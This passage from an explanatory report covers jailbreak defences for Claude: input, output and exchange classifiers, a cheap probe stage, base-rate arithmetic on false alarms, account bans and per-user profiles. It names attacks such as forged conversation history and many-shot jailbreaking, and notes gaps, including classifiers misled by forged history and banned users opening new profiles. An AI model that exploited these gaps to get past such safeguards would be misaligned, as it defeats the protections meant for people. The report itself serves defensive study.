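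The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers trained a second version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it automatically on jailbreaks that they had kept out of its training. The model alone refused 14% of these attempts, and with the filters it refused over 95%. The filters raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. These figures are for the second version, while the 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, so the study doesn't show that one system could resist human attackers while adding few refusals and little computation.

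Sharma and colleagues say the output filter counters many common universal jailbreaks, including many-shot jailbreaking. Their paper came out about two months before Microsoft described the Context Compliance Attack and gives no separate result for that attack.

### Judging the question and the answer together

An output filter that never reads the conversation may lack information it needs. Suppose a filter has to stop a model from revealing how novels end. If a user asks who the murderer was and the model replies "the gardener", the filter has to read the question to recognise the spoiler.

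Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this weakness in Anthropic's earlier filters. They also found that the input filter missed some harmful requests that became easier to recognize once the model started to answer. They replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then rereads it alongside the reply as the model writes.

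Unlike the simpler output filter, the exchange classifier reads the caller's version of the history, so a forged conversation might mislead it as well as the model. Cunningham and colleagues don't report testing forged history, but in their tests with human attackers the exchange classifier did better overall than the output filter.

Attacks that get past filters can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one such attack and to 49% with another. Given this difference, Cunningham and colleagues warn that someone may find an attack that lowers accuracy less.

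#### Reducing the cost

The first exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair of filters. The researchers made later versions cheaper by checking all traffic with a light filter and passing only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. Because the light filter doesn't refuse anything itself, it can flag many harmless exchanges without inconveniencing anyone.

In the final version, the light filter is a linear probe. It works like Ye and colleagues' role probes, but scores each token for harm instead of role.

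The probe adds almost no computation because it reads internal activity that the model already produces. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

A single odd token can produce a high score, so the researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens. Harmful exchanges can also begin harmlessly, but the label applies to the whole exchange, so ordinary training would raise the probe's scores for any beginning that harmful and harmless exchanges share. They therefore gave the most weight to the places where the probe's scores for harm were highest.

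When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the server combines the two scores as 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier. The combination performs better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

#### The results

People attacked each system with eight questions about the same four kinds of weapon. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

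| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost, compared with older filters | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

If the older filters added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as Sharma and colleagues' filters did, the final version would add less than 1%.

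The evidence for better protection is weaker because the counts are small. At the older filters' rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, there would still be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests, and the systems protected different Claude models.

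Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with the first paper's 0.38%. Their own version of the older filters had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the final design. The two intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates than the final one.

About 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version produced no universal jailbreak. The paid testers found none in the two-stage version either, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Finding no universal jailbreak in a bounty programme therefore doesn't establish that none exists. The filters also cover a narrow range of subjects, so they weren't trained to block a forged history that leads to advice on fraud.

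### Blocking attacks without too many false alarms

Even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it flags something, because harmful requests are rare. Let b be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged request is really harmful is

P(harmful | flagged) = cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

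Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day the filter flags 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

If the company lowers the threshold, the filter might catch 99 harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. The company would stop four more attacks a day but block about 9,000 more harmless requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm, so a company might accept the extra blocking for biological weapons but not for swearing.

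A two-stage design makes the trade-off easier. In Anthropic's trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. For every million exchanges, that is 55,000 closer checks but only 500 refusals. (The 500 would include any correct refusals, so the rate of false alarms is somewhat lower.)

False alarms affect some users more than others. A chemistry teacher is more likely to trigger a filter for chemical weapons than someone who wants help with a poem. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

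### Acting against accounts

In the invented service, banning an account after one flag would remove about ten innocent people for every attacker, if each request came from a different account. Repeated flags are better evidence. Someone who sends 100 harmless requests would trigger the filter 0.1 times on average, while an attacker who sends 100 forged histories would trigger it about 95 times. (A toxicologist could still trigger it often.)

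Many of the attacks described earlier need this kind of persistence. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts per request, and the attackers in Anthropic's tests found one high-risk vulnerability for every 50,000 to 200,000 queries. A ban can interrupt the search even when each failed attempt costs the attacker very little.

The provider can spot a pattern only if it keeps a record of earlier requests. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule makes this possible for its Fable and Mythos models. Retrying also costs some callers money. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for certain refusals that arrive before any output, including refusals of requests about biological subjects and of attempts to extract reasoning. It chose the categories where it measures few false alarms.

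Anthropic may warn, suspend or ban users who break its policies. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), compared with the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous half-year. These totals include every kind of violation, such as using Claude from an unsupported region, so they don't show how many jailbreakers Anthropic caught or why the number rose.

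Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. Neither percentage measures how often the company bans the wrong person, because most banned users didn't appeal. Some may have had fake accounts that weren't worth defending, and others may have given up.

A mistaken suspension can affect many people when the customer is a company. In April 2026, a business lost access to Claude for more than 60 accounts at once. The technology news site Tom's Hardware reported that access was later restored, and that the only apparent explanation was a false alarm, probably from an automated system. Anthropic's help pages describe a similar case, where a user's own account is in good standing but Anthropic has paused an organization they belong to. The user can ask for a review.

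#### Enforcement against one end customer

Account enforcement is harder when a business sells a product built on the API. Suppose a language school runs a tutoring app on Claude with 10,000 students, and one student edits the conversation stored in their browser to forge the tutor's replies. All the requests reach Anthropic through the school's account. Anthropic could ban the school and cut off 9,999 other students, or leave the account alone and rely on the school to find the attacker.

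Anthropic introduced user profiles on 20 October 2026 to deal with this. The school registers each student, gets an ID for them, and includes it in every request it sends for that student. If Anthropic's safety staff or systems identify the attacker, they can restrict or ban only that profile. The school can look up whether Anthropic has acted against a profile, and a beta feature can notify it automatically.

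Anthropic's *List User Profiles* divides a platform's end customers into people who use its product and companies to which it resells access to Claude. A profile can also record an approval, for example for cybersecurity work, so the same system can give a trusted customer more access.

The weak point of the profiles is identity, since Anthropic's *User Profiles* says that the company doesn't verify the country or account opening date that a platform gives for a customer. A banned student could open a second account with the school and get a new profile, unless the school checks who its students are. A dishonest reseller could split one attacker's requests among many profiles to make the pattern harder to find, though Anthropic can still act against the whole organization. Anthropic has published no figures on how well the profiles work.

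### Open-weight models run privately

Filters and account controls, like checks on the history, don't constrain someone who runs an open-weight model privately. That person can leave out the output filter, nobody else logs the requests, and there is no account to ban. They can also leave out a probe, which reads the model's internal activity but is separate software that the model doesn't need in order to work.

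A company could publish a filter with its open-weight model. This would help developers who want to protect their users, but it wouldn't stop a jailbreaker, who has no reason to turn the filter on. Someone banned from a closed service can also download an open-weight model, so the ban denies them only the help that the open-weight model can't give.
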